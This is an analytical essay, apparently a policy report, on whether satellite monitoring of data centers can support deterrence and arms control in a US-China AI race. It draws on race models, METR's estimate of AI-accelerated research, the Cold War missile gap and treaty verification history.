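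Satellites partly solve this problem, because a government can photograph a particular building without permission and then ask what it is for, without having to prove that a recursion is under way. The rival may still refuse to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival who rejects talks and transparency, and protects its project despite repeated warnings, would confirm its hostile intentions. But the rival might only be protecting trade secrets, or military work unrelated to superintelligence.

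### Whether a rival would back down

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the policy institute RAND, doubt that the threat would work even if the deterring state could see what its rival was doing. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a country would lose about as much by stopping its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop.

The problem is worse if sabotage can fail. If an attack has a 70 percent chance of ending the program, a government that carries on still has a 30 percent chance of getting what it wants, compared with none if it stops. Only the other harm from an attack, such as casualties or a wider war, would give it a reason to stop.

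Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival's AI development. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes halted it, though he calls this a limited sample. If sabotage only caused delay, the attacker would have to threaten targets outside the AI program, with a much higher risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose slower methods that seemed less threatening. Some of that protection, such as new tunnels, might be visible from orbit.

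In December 2025, Delaney tried to put a number on all this. He took the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage, and estimated three probabilities:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 percent.
- If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: about 60 percent.
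- If both of those happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 percent.

Multiplying these estimates, which are personal judgments, gives 25 percent. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent.

Delaney's first probability includes China's ability to see what the United States was doing, which he doesn't estimate separately. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress fairly well, partly because American security is too weak to prevent it. If better security cut the first probability to 50 percent, the overall figure would fall to 18 percent. He also says that even if MAIM took hold, its survival would depend heavily on verification, because a state that couldn't check on its rival would be under pressure to cheat first.

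Two RAND papers propose alternatives that rely less on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the concerns that intelligence is unreliable and that there is no obvious threshold for attack, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make AI systems and infrastructure more resilient, without slowing American progress.

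A government that expected to survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack over a doubtful satellite image. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side to leave its AI projects open to attack.

### Progress that leaves no new building

A recursion would be hardest to detect remotely if it began in a data center that Epoch had mapped years earlier, because the owner wouldn't need to clear land, pour concrete or add chillers. Something milder has already happened at Anthropic, where AI seems to have made research much faster without a matching increase in computing capacity.

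METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this from inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

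METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on an index of test scores, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

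That last finding matters most for satellite monitoring. An analyst who measured every Anthropic data center perfectly but assumed that progress followed computing capacity would have missed the acceleration. Epoch revised its power estimate for Colossus 1 twice in the fall of 2026, but an analyst could not have learned from either figure how much research AI was doing for Anthropic.

Even with inside access, METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. A foreign intelligence service that stole the same documents might still not know whether Anthropic was close to a recursion.

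A rival would learn less from what Anthropic published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. Its public risk report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

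The public also learned about this late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 weeks after July 15, found it plausible that models from that date had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a recursion takes only months, a delay that long could use up much of the time a rival has to respond.

METR's findings show how a company could gradually approach a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, although what METR found does not qualify, because their definition excludes research in which AI only assists people. AI would do a little more of the work each month, and there might be no particular day on which the work became a recursion.

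Abecassis worries that a recursion could also move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be plenty for rivals to respond. Rivals can count on having that long only if they know when the recursion started.

Better security at AI companies would make this even harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a system based on threats of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state groups, but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who favor MAIM. Few companies are likely to want weaker security, because a spy who can see how good a model is may also be able to steal it.

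### A red line measured in megawatts

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line earlier, where rivals can monitor it, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing capacity in data centers. States would then prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of trying to stop it at the last moment. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

A cap on the power of a single site is one of the easiest limits to check from outside. A government could say that no data center may have more than 500 MW of IT power, and owners would know exactly what the rule meant. Large sites take so long to build that a rival would have time to object before the computers were running. If an attack destroyed the cooling and power equipment, satellites could show whether the owner was replacing it.

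Even so, a sharp limit becomes blurry when rivals have to estimate power from satellite images. If the errors are lognormal and stay within Epoch's factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, the chance of accusing a site of breaking a 500 MW limit depends on how much margin the accuser allows:

| True IT power | Accused if the estimate is above 500 MW | Accused if the estimate is above 700 MW |
|---|---|---|
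| 350 MW | 9% | Less than 1% |
| 500 MW | 50% | 10% |
| 700 MW | 90% | 50% |
| 980 MW | More than 99% | 90% |

A government that wanted few false accusations would choose the higher threshold. It would then have only an even chance of catching a site 40 percent over the limit, and would reliably catch only sites nearly twice the limit. A 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a site that is obeying the rule may be acceptable if the first response is a diplomatic question, but it is much too high if the response is bombing.

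The same power also supports different amounts of computing. With 500 MW, an owner could run about 240,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's rate, or 590,000 at Colossus 2's. China would probably object to a power limit that gave American companies more than twice as much computing capacity. A limit in H100-equivalents would be fairer, but rivals would then have to know which chips were inside each data center.

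Agreeing on a power limit would also be hard. A 500 MW limit would put the United States in violation immediately, because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each have about twice that much. A 1,200 MW limit would allow both sites and any recursion their owners ran there.

The United States or China could also stay under a per-site limit by building more sites. Ten 100 MW sites have as much power as one 1,000 MW site. A limit on each country's total would prevent this, and some of the errors in the estimates for individual sites would cancel out. But a rival would then have to find nearly all of the country's data centers, and Epoch's map covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

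A power limit would also catch the wrong projects. A 600 MW site trying to automate AI research would violate a 500 MW limit, and so would a 600 MW site that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid attacking data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", but a site's power use doesn't show whether that is all it does.

This could weaken the threat itself. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. A government would find it even harder to justify attacking a half-built site that might be meant for chatbots. The rival would know this and might keep building.

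One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people worry about. In the same interviews, a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description reasonably fits a power limit, which is easy to understand but doesn't depend on what the computers are doing.

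Owners can also gain computing capacity without using more power. If Huawei could install chips like those at Colossus 2, Horinger would have about 2.5 times as much capacity at the same power. Satellites might show trucks arriving, but the cooling equipment could stay the same.

Better algorithms would force the limit lower still. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 1,000 MW would have to fall to 250 MW after two years to keep that ability out of reach. METR measured test scores, not efficiency, but if algorithms also began improving twice as fast, the limit would have to fall to about 63 MW in the same two years. Epoch's map covers sites that small much less thoroughly than the giant ones.

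## Judging whether being seen calms or speeds a race

A government that watches a rival's data centers also learns how far ahead or behind the rival is. That knowledge can change how both behave, even if neither has threatened sabotage under an arrangement like MAIM.

The hopeful view is that monitoring calms a race, because governments race hardest when they are frightened and badly informed. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. A government with good images of its rival's sites is less likely to race against a project that doesn't exist. It should also get a year or more of warning before a very large site opens,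 and it can accept limits with some confidence that it would notice a big violation.

But the same images could show a leading country that its lead is small, and it might cut back on safety testing to stay in front. A country that is behind might respond to a rival's new campus by building its own. Either country could use the images to choose targets.

Learning that a rival is less of a threat doesn't always slow a project, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

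### A race that ignorance makes safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, treat an AI race as a game. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum called µ. The team then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

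A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability, µ, is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and µ is 2. One has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.25, and both know this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, it would score 0.9. The other team could then win by choosing 0.34, giving it a score of 0.91 and a 34 percent chance of success. It would get nothing from losing, so it would take that chance.

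The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.25, the capability gap between the teams. It then scores 1.25, which the other team could match only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. In general, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the same leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, because it doesn't know that its rival is so close. The chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety.

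Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, each increase in information makes disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. Doubling µ to 4 in the first row therefore cuts the risk of disaster to about 8 percent when teams know only their own capability, but only to 23 percent when they know each other's too.

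The last row is an exception. Both teams are weak there and gain a lot by cutting corners, so secrecy makes them both reckless, while openness at least lets a team with a clear lead be more careful.

More competitors also make openness more dangerous. In the first row, when capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

### When luck also matters

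Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is too strong, because luck matters in research and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their version, two states compete, and a number called decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance is worth:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

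A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 77 percent if it is 6, and 98 percent if it is 20.

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chances. When decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead, even when its rival is close. Openness then does more good than harm, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

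However, the danger of openness doesn't keep growing as decisiveness rises. If decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, the formulas from 2013 apply, and with the same values they give a 49 percent chance of disaster in both cases. In this example, publishing capabilities does noticeable harm only over a middle range of decisiveness.

Disclosure is thus most likely to help when research is unpredictable and the gap between rivals turns out to be wide. It is most likely to do harm when rivals are nearly level, dislike each other and believe that a small lead will decide the race.

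Decisiveness can change as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and the race became more dangerous. A disclosure policy that calmed rivals early in an AI race could therefore be harmful near the end.

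A wide gap between rivals may lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier study by the same group found more risk from a wide gap when enmity is high, presumably because the trailing state is desperate.

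Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Long-range missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. There is only one case of each kind, and the researchers chose the cases themselves. South Africa's secret bombs may have provoked no race simply because neither superpower had reason to race South Africa.

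### How well the models fit data centers

Both models assume that states learn each other's capability. Satellites reveal computing capacity, which is only part of that capability, so they can mislead a leader who relies on them.

In the two-team example, the leader's capability could be 1.75 and its rival's 1.5, while the rival has so few data centers that satellites make its capability look like 0.75. The leader thinks it is a full point ahead and chooses complete safety, which gives it a score of 0.75. The rival knows the true gap, so it chooses a safety level just under 0.75 and wins, with about a 25 percent chance of disaster. The leader loses because of its mistake, but the mistake also makes disaster less likely. If the leader had known the truth, it would have lowered its safety to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would have been 75 percent.

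American officials had a milder surprise of this kind when DeepSeek released R1. A government that has been surprised once may distrust reassuring satellite images afterward and assume the worst.

Both models also treat capability as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. That is doubtful for AI, since a country can build a large data center in one to three years. The models therefore leave out the most obvious way visibility could speed up a race, which is that each side builds more when it sees the other building.

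Neither the public nor the private version of the game allows for one side seeing better than the other, as China does now because so many American records are public. Neither version would apply if Washington overestimated Chinese capacity while Beijing saw American capacity clearly.

The models do capture well that both sides can see large data centers and that each knows the other can see them. A government therefore can't count on keeping its overall scale secret, but how much its developers can do with the hardware remains private. Whether this mix of visible hardware and private ability is safer than full openness depends on how closely hardware tracks ability, which neither model includes.

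### The missile gap

The best-known case of satellites easing a fear began with an overestimate of Soviet bombers. In 1955, Soviet officers flew the same bombers over an air show several times, and Western attachés counted them as new ones each time. American analysts also measured the floor area of Soviet bomber factories, assumed very high production, and concluded that the Soviet Union might have 500 bombers by 1961.

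In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, says that when CIA economists showed that Soviet factories couldn't be producing so many bombers, other analysts decided the Soviets must be building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. The forecast of 500, he says, didn't change.

Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. William Whalen, a Soviet spy working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had access to secret estimates of Soviet forces, so Khrushchev could find out what American analysts believed while trying to fool them.

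The estimates came down sharply in 1961:

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number, according to later historians | 4 |

The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September figure is from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a formerly top-secret estimate by all the agencies. The declassified text still omits many of the lines about new evidence, but Kaplan credits spy planes and satellites.

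According to the September estimate, analysts knew what to look for because they had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range. Epoch's researchers similarly recognized Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because they resembled ones in Indiana. The analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. Two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places they had not suspected.

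That left plenty of room for argument. The Air Force's intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. Day says in *Of myths and missiles* that only a satellite mission in late 1961 proved that ICBMs were not filling the unexplored parts of Siberia. Even then, according to Kaplan, Air Force officers showed slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and said it could contain a missile.

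#### What Washington did with the news

Visibility does not always calm a race. It did not lead the United States to cancel many of its own missiles, and the country had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Timothy Naftali, another historian on the JFK Library panel, says President Kennedy asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many. The answer was that the Soviets could start a major program tomorrow and be ahead in four years.

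A photograph couldn't settle that question. John Prados, also on the panel, compares the problem to a city's trains. Anyone can count the cars running today, but nobody can look up what officials will decide about replacing them in ten years. American analysts then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says estimates in the 1960s understated how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

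The corrected count did have some effect. Naftali says Washington began to worry less about a Soviet attack and more about Soviet influence in poorer countries, and put more effort into counterinsurgency. Kennedy might have bought even more missiles if he had still believed in the gap.

The way Washington revealed what it knew may have increased the danger. The deputy defense secretary announced in a public speech that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about missiles, and Naftali argues that Khrushchev decided to frighten the Americans by putting pressure on them worldwide, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, but nobody in the administration seems to have suggested using it to tell him what Washington knew.

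Naftali's explanation of the crisis is one historian's judgment, but it points to a danger that neither race model includes. A government may need others to overestimate it. If China's leaders believed that an exaggerated view of their AI program was protecting them, a precise public estimate of their weakness might push them to act rashly.

Secrecy also kept Eisenhower from explaining why he had reason to doubt the gap, since doing so would have revealed the U-2 spy plane. Meanwhile, the Air Force leaked its own high figures to the press. Public monitoring of data centers avoids this problem because anyone can check Epoch's images, but politicians can still choose the number that suits them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Air Force's projections were consistently the highest and that Kennedy chose to believe them. The top of Epoch's range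 for Horinger is almost four times the bottom, so politicians could quote either an alarming figure or a reassuring one.

### Spy satellites and war since 1950

The missile gap is a single case. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) looked for a pattern across pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, recording which states had reconnaissance satellites and which pairs became involved in military disputes with high casualties.

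Pairs of countries were significantly less likely to have such a dispute when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke say the finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

They attribute this to the openness of satellite spying. A human spy is useful only until someone finds out, so governments keep what the spy learns secret and may save it for an attack. Satellites keep working even though everyone knows they are overhead. A government planning an invasion knows that its target will probably see the troops gathering, and the target has less reason to strike first out of fear of a surprise attack.

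The evidence is suggestive, but it can't show that satellites caused the peace. Few countries had satellites during most of this period, and those that did were unusually rich and powerful. The first two, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had thousands of nuclear weapons, which gave them another strong reason to avoid war. Controlling for national power removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all.

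The study also measured deadly conflict, not arms races. Two states can watch each other closely, avoid war and still spend decades building weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. For AI, the finding is therefore more relevant to whether a state would launch a surprise attack on its rival than to whether it would build fewer data centers.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the idea soon after publication. The month before, Early and Gartzke had written in Good Authority that satellites had made a surprise invasion impossible and that the size and cost of an open invasion might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They cautioned that satellites can show what a country is doing but not why.

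Afterward they conceded in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They still credited images of the buildup with helping other countries respond faster, and American and British predictions with forcing Russian commanders to change their plans. But Putin had also used the visible buildup to make demands of NATO, and many observers thought he was bluffing. A government could similarly display a giant data center to win concessions while its rivals argued about whether it was bluffing.

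### The published gap between American and Chinese computing

Epoch's finding that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity could support very different policies. An American official could use it to argue that there is time for more safety testing, or that export controls are working and Washington should tighten them. A Chinese official could use it to ask for a bigger budget.

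It is too early to see a reaction in construction, because the comparison appeared in November 2026 and large sites take years to build. Companies in both countries also build data centers to serve customers, so a new campus wouldn't show that anyone had responded to an estimate. Evidence about what leaders thought may take much longer to emerge. Historians learned how Khrushchev reacted to losing his bluff from Soviet records that became available about four decades later.

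The race models imply that a leader should feel safe enough to be careful when both sides believe its lead is wide. That may be true of a lead in hardware, but American developers compare their AI models with Chinese ones, and these can be close in ability even if the data centers behind them are not comparable. A developer who sees a rival's model catching up may cut corners on safety, regardless of what satellites show about the rival's data centers.

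Estimates from images are probably most useful for countering exaggeration. Envision's claim that one building in Ulanqab can deliver a million petaflops resembles Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages. An American politician who believed it could announce a computing gap. A researcher with a recent image could check whether the building has nearly enough cooling and power equipment for a million chips, which might end the scare in weeks instead of years.

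Publishing the method makes it easier to fool, though. Khrushchev needed a spy to learn what American analysts believed, but anyone can read how Epoch estimates a data center's power use from its cooling fans. An owner who wanted to look stronger could install cooling units it didn't need and run the fans, although this would be expensive at the scale of a whole country. A government would find it harder to look weaker, because working computers need cooling.

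### Data centers as military targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data center in Bahrain when it exploded nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

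The strikes damaged buildings, cut power to equipment and put two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's UAE region out of service. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the damage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, and Iran threatened other data centers in the region.

Iran was already at war when it struck Amazon's data centers, so the strikes were not an attempt to stop an AI project from getting too far ahead. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a barrage against several Gulf states, one day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The US military does use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the Iranian strikes affected its work.

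Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the cloud runs in buildings with addresses, which a drone can hit. The attacks show that a state at war may treat commercial data centers as targets. This weakens the argument that visibility calms a race, because a map that reassures one state can also help another choose targets.

It is less clear how much public monitoring adds to the danger. Amazon openly sells cloud services from both countries, so Iran could have learned without Epoch that there were data centers there. The United States and China can find each other's large sites with their own satellites. Published coordinates and images of cooling equipment would help a weaker state or an armed group much more.

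Fear of attack could also make sites harder to see. If owners respond to the Gulf strikes by putting cooling equipment behind walls, spreading chips over more buildings or moving them underground, their rivals will know less about how much computing power they have. An owner that does this purely for defense might still look as if it were hiding a program.

### When the images stop

Most public monitoring depends on companies that can stop selling images. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France then refused to sell it any more. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* says the refusal gave the United States a temporary monopoly on routine satellite reconnaissance of the battlefield.

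The refusal helped the coalition that was preparing to drive Iraq out, and few people would object to that. In a crisis between two AI powers, a similar cutoff would keep target information from some attackers. It would also deny satellite images to public researchers and countries without their own satellites, just when rumors about secret sites and sudden expansions would be hardest to check.

Washington and Beijing would still have their own satellites, and they might even welcome some privacy. Good Authority points out that in 1962, American control over aerial photographs kept the Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for the first days of the crisis. This gave Kennedy time to decide what to do before the public knew. Today, a subscriber to commercial satellite images might publish similar evidence within hours and force a president to respond at once.

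A government that bases its restraint on public estimates should therefore expect to lose access to them in a war, and perhaps shortly before one. A cutoff would affect long-term judgments least, because data centers grow slowly and month-old images remain nearly accurate. It would make it much harder to tell whether a site had just been attacked, repaired or switched on.

### Conditions for a steadier rivalry

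Visibility is most likely to calm a rivalry when it corrects an exaggerated fear, as it did in 1961 and as it would in an American panic over Envision's million petaflops. If two countries are closer than they thought, accurate information gives both a reason to hurry.

The effect of being seen also depends on what governments think they are racing for. Governments that expect AI to spread gradually, with each side catching up after a few months, can tolerate seeing a rival close behind. If they believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, even a small lead is worth taking great risks for. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid AI progress could make a race more dangerous. Progress since then has been rapid, so governments now have better grounds for believing that small leads matter.

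For satellite images to reassure rivals, the amount of hardware a developer has must remain a fair guide to what its AI can do. The images are more reassuring while the strongest models need giant new sites, because a rival then can't jump ahead without construction that others would see.

Each side needs to see the other about equally well and to know that it does. China could narrow the current gap by publishing the power and chip types of its largest sites, but it would have to weigh that against giving an attacker better information.

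Finally, governments need a way to use what they learn to calm the race. In 1961, Washington discovered that it was ahead, announced it and kept building. It might instead have told Khrushchev privately and offered to slow its own program if he slowed his. Under such a deal, each side could use its satellites to check that the other was keeping its word. A government that learns it is ahead and has no deal to propose may decide that the safest response is to extend its lead.

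## What declarations and inspections add

A government can use satellites to check a rival's promise only if the promise concerns something outdoors. Without asking permission, it can learn that the rival is building a large data center, roughly how much power the site could use, and often whether the site's fans are turning. The government usually needs the owner's help to find out which chips are inside, what they are computing and for whom. It also needs help to judge whether its list of sites is complete, because photographs of known sites can't rule out the existence of others.

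American and Soviet negotiators faced much the same problem in verifying limits on missiles. They limited things that satellites could count, agreed not to hide them, and later added declarations and inspections. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over 50 years.

### Limits that satellites could check

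The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on offensive weapons banned work on new silos for intercontinental missiles after July 1 of that year, but it didn't list how many either country already had. Negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because a silo's large construction site is harder to hide than a spare missile in a shed.

A counting rule uses something visible as a proxy for what matters. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, had one for warheads, because satellites can't show how many are under a missile's nose cone. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them.

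An AI agreement could similarly treat every megawatt as if it ran the most efficient chips on the market. At the Colossus 2 rate, Horinger would then count as 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. China would surely object, but it could qualify for the lower figure by letting inspectors see the chips.

The 1972 ban on concealment needed interpretation too. American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with large shelters, and the Soviet Union complained that its satellites couldn't see the silos. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters to about half their size. The two governments had a permanent commission for such complaints.

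Such a commission would have a lot of work with data centers, because some owners already keep generators, substations or cooling equipment out of sight for ordinary reasons. An AI agreement would have to specify which equipment must stay visible.

### Reports and visits

In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, American negotiators supplied the figures for Soviet forces as well as their own. The Soviet Union first handed over official counts of its weapons for SALT II. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the 1991 START I treaty came with a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. The treaty also led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

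START I also made some weapons easier to count by satellite. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to move certain mobile missiles and bombers into the open.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants for up to 13 years, but they couldn't enter the plants. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile.

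Inspections can also stop. New START allowed 18 a year (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026, though satellites kept working throughout.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country might help guide interceptors. In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

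Moscow said the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. American analysts doubted this because the radar looked like Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, and the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation. In September 1987, Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress look around the site, which was still years from completion. The dispute lasted until the fall of 1989, when Moscow agreed to tear the radar down and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

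Satellite images revealed the radar before it could operate, but neither the images nor the visit established what it was for. The United States still had a strong case because the rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced, and a good satellite could show both.

Scher and colleagues would require all but the smallest groups of AI chips to be at declared sites. A large undeclared AI data center would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. If a treaty banned only data centers "for training superintelligence", the accuser would have to argue about what the data center was for.

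### Monitoring that gives too much away

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame monitoring. Weak monitoring lets each side cheat, but monitoring strong enough to catch cheating may also show a rival where to strike. Sometimes the least monitoring that would catch a cheater reveals more than a state can safely show. No agreement is then acceptable to both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

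Their main case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had wide powers to search for banned weapons, and Saddam Hussein obstructed them, partly because he feared that the same access would help the United States attack him. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the forces protecting him. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those forces in December 1998.

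*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War required verification. One covers chemical weapons, and the other covered conventional forces in Europe but has been abandoned by its members.

For AI, the danger is clearest in the register that Scher and colleagues propose, which would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every covered group. They point out that assets gathered in one place are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and their draft agreement would let members attack AI hardware as a last resort to prevent superintelligence. A government that signed would give its rival a list of targets and, in some circumstances, legal grounds for attacking them.

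The United States and the Soviet Union could share their silos' coordinates partly because each had missile submarines that the other couldn't reliably find. No country is known to have a comparable reserve of hidden data centers.

Inspectors could also learn how a company connects its chips, and a badly designed monitoring device could become a way to steal a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes analyzing the data confidentially on devices that both sides have examined. This would reduce the risk of theft, but a rival would still have the list of targets.

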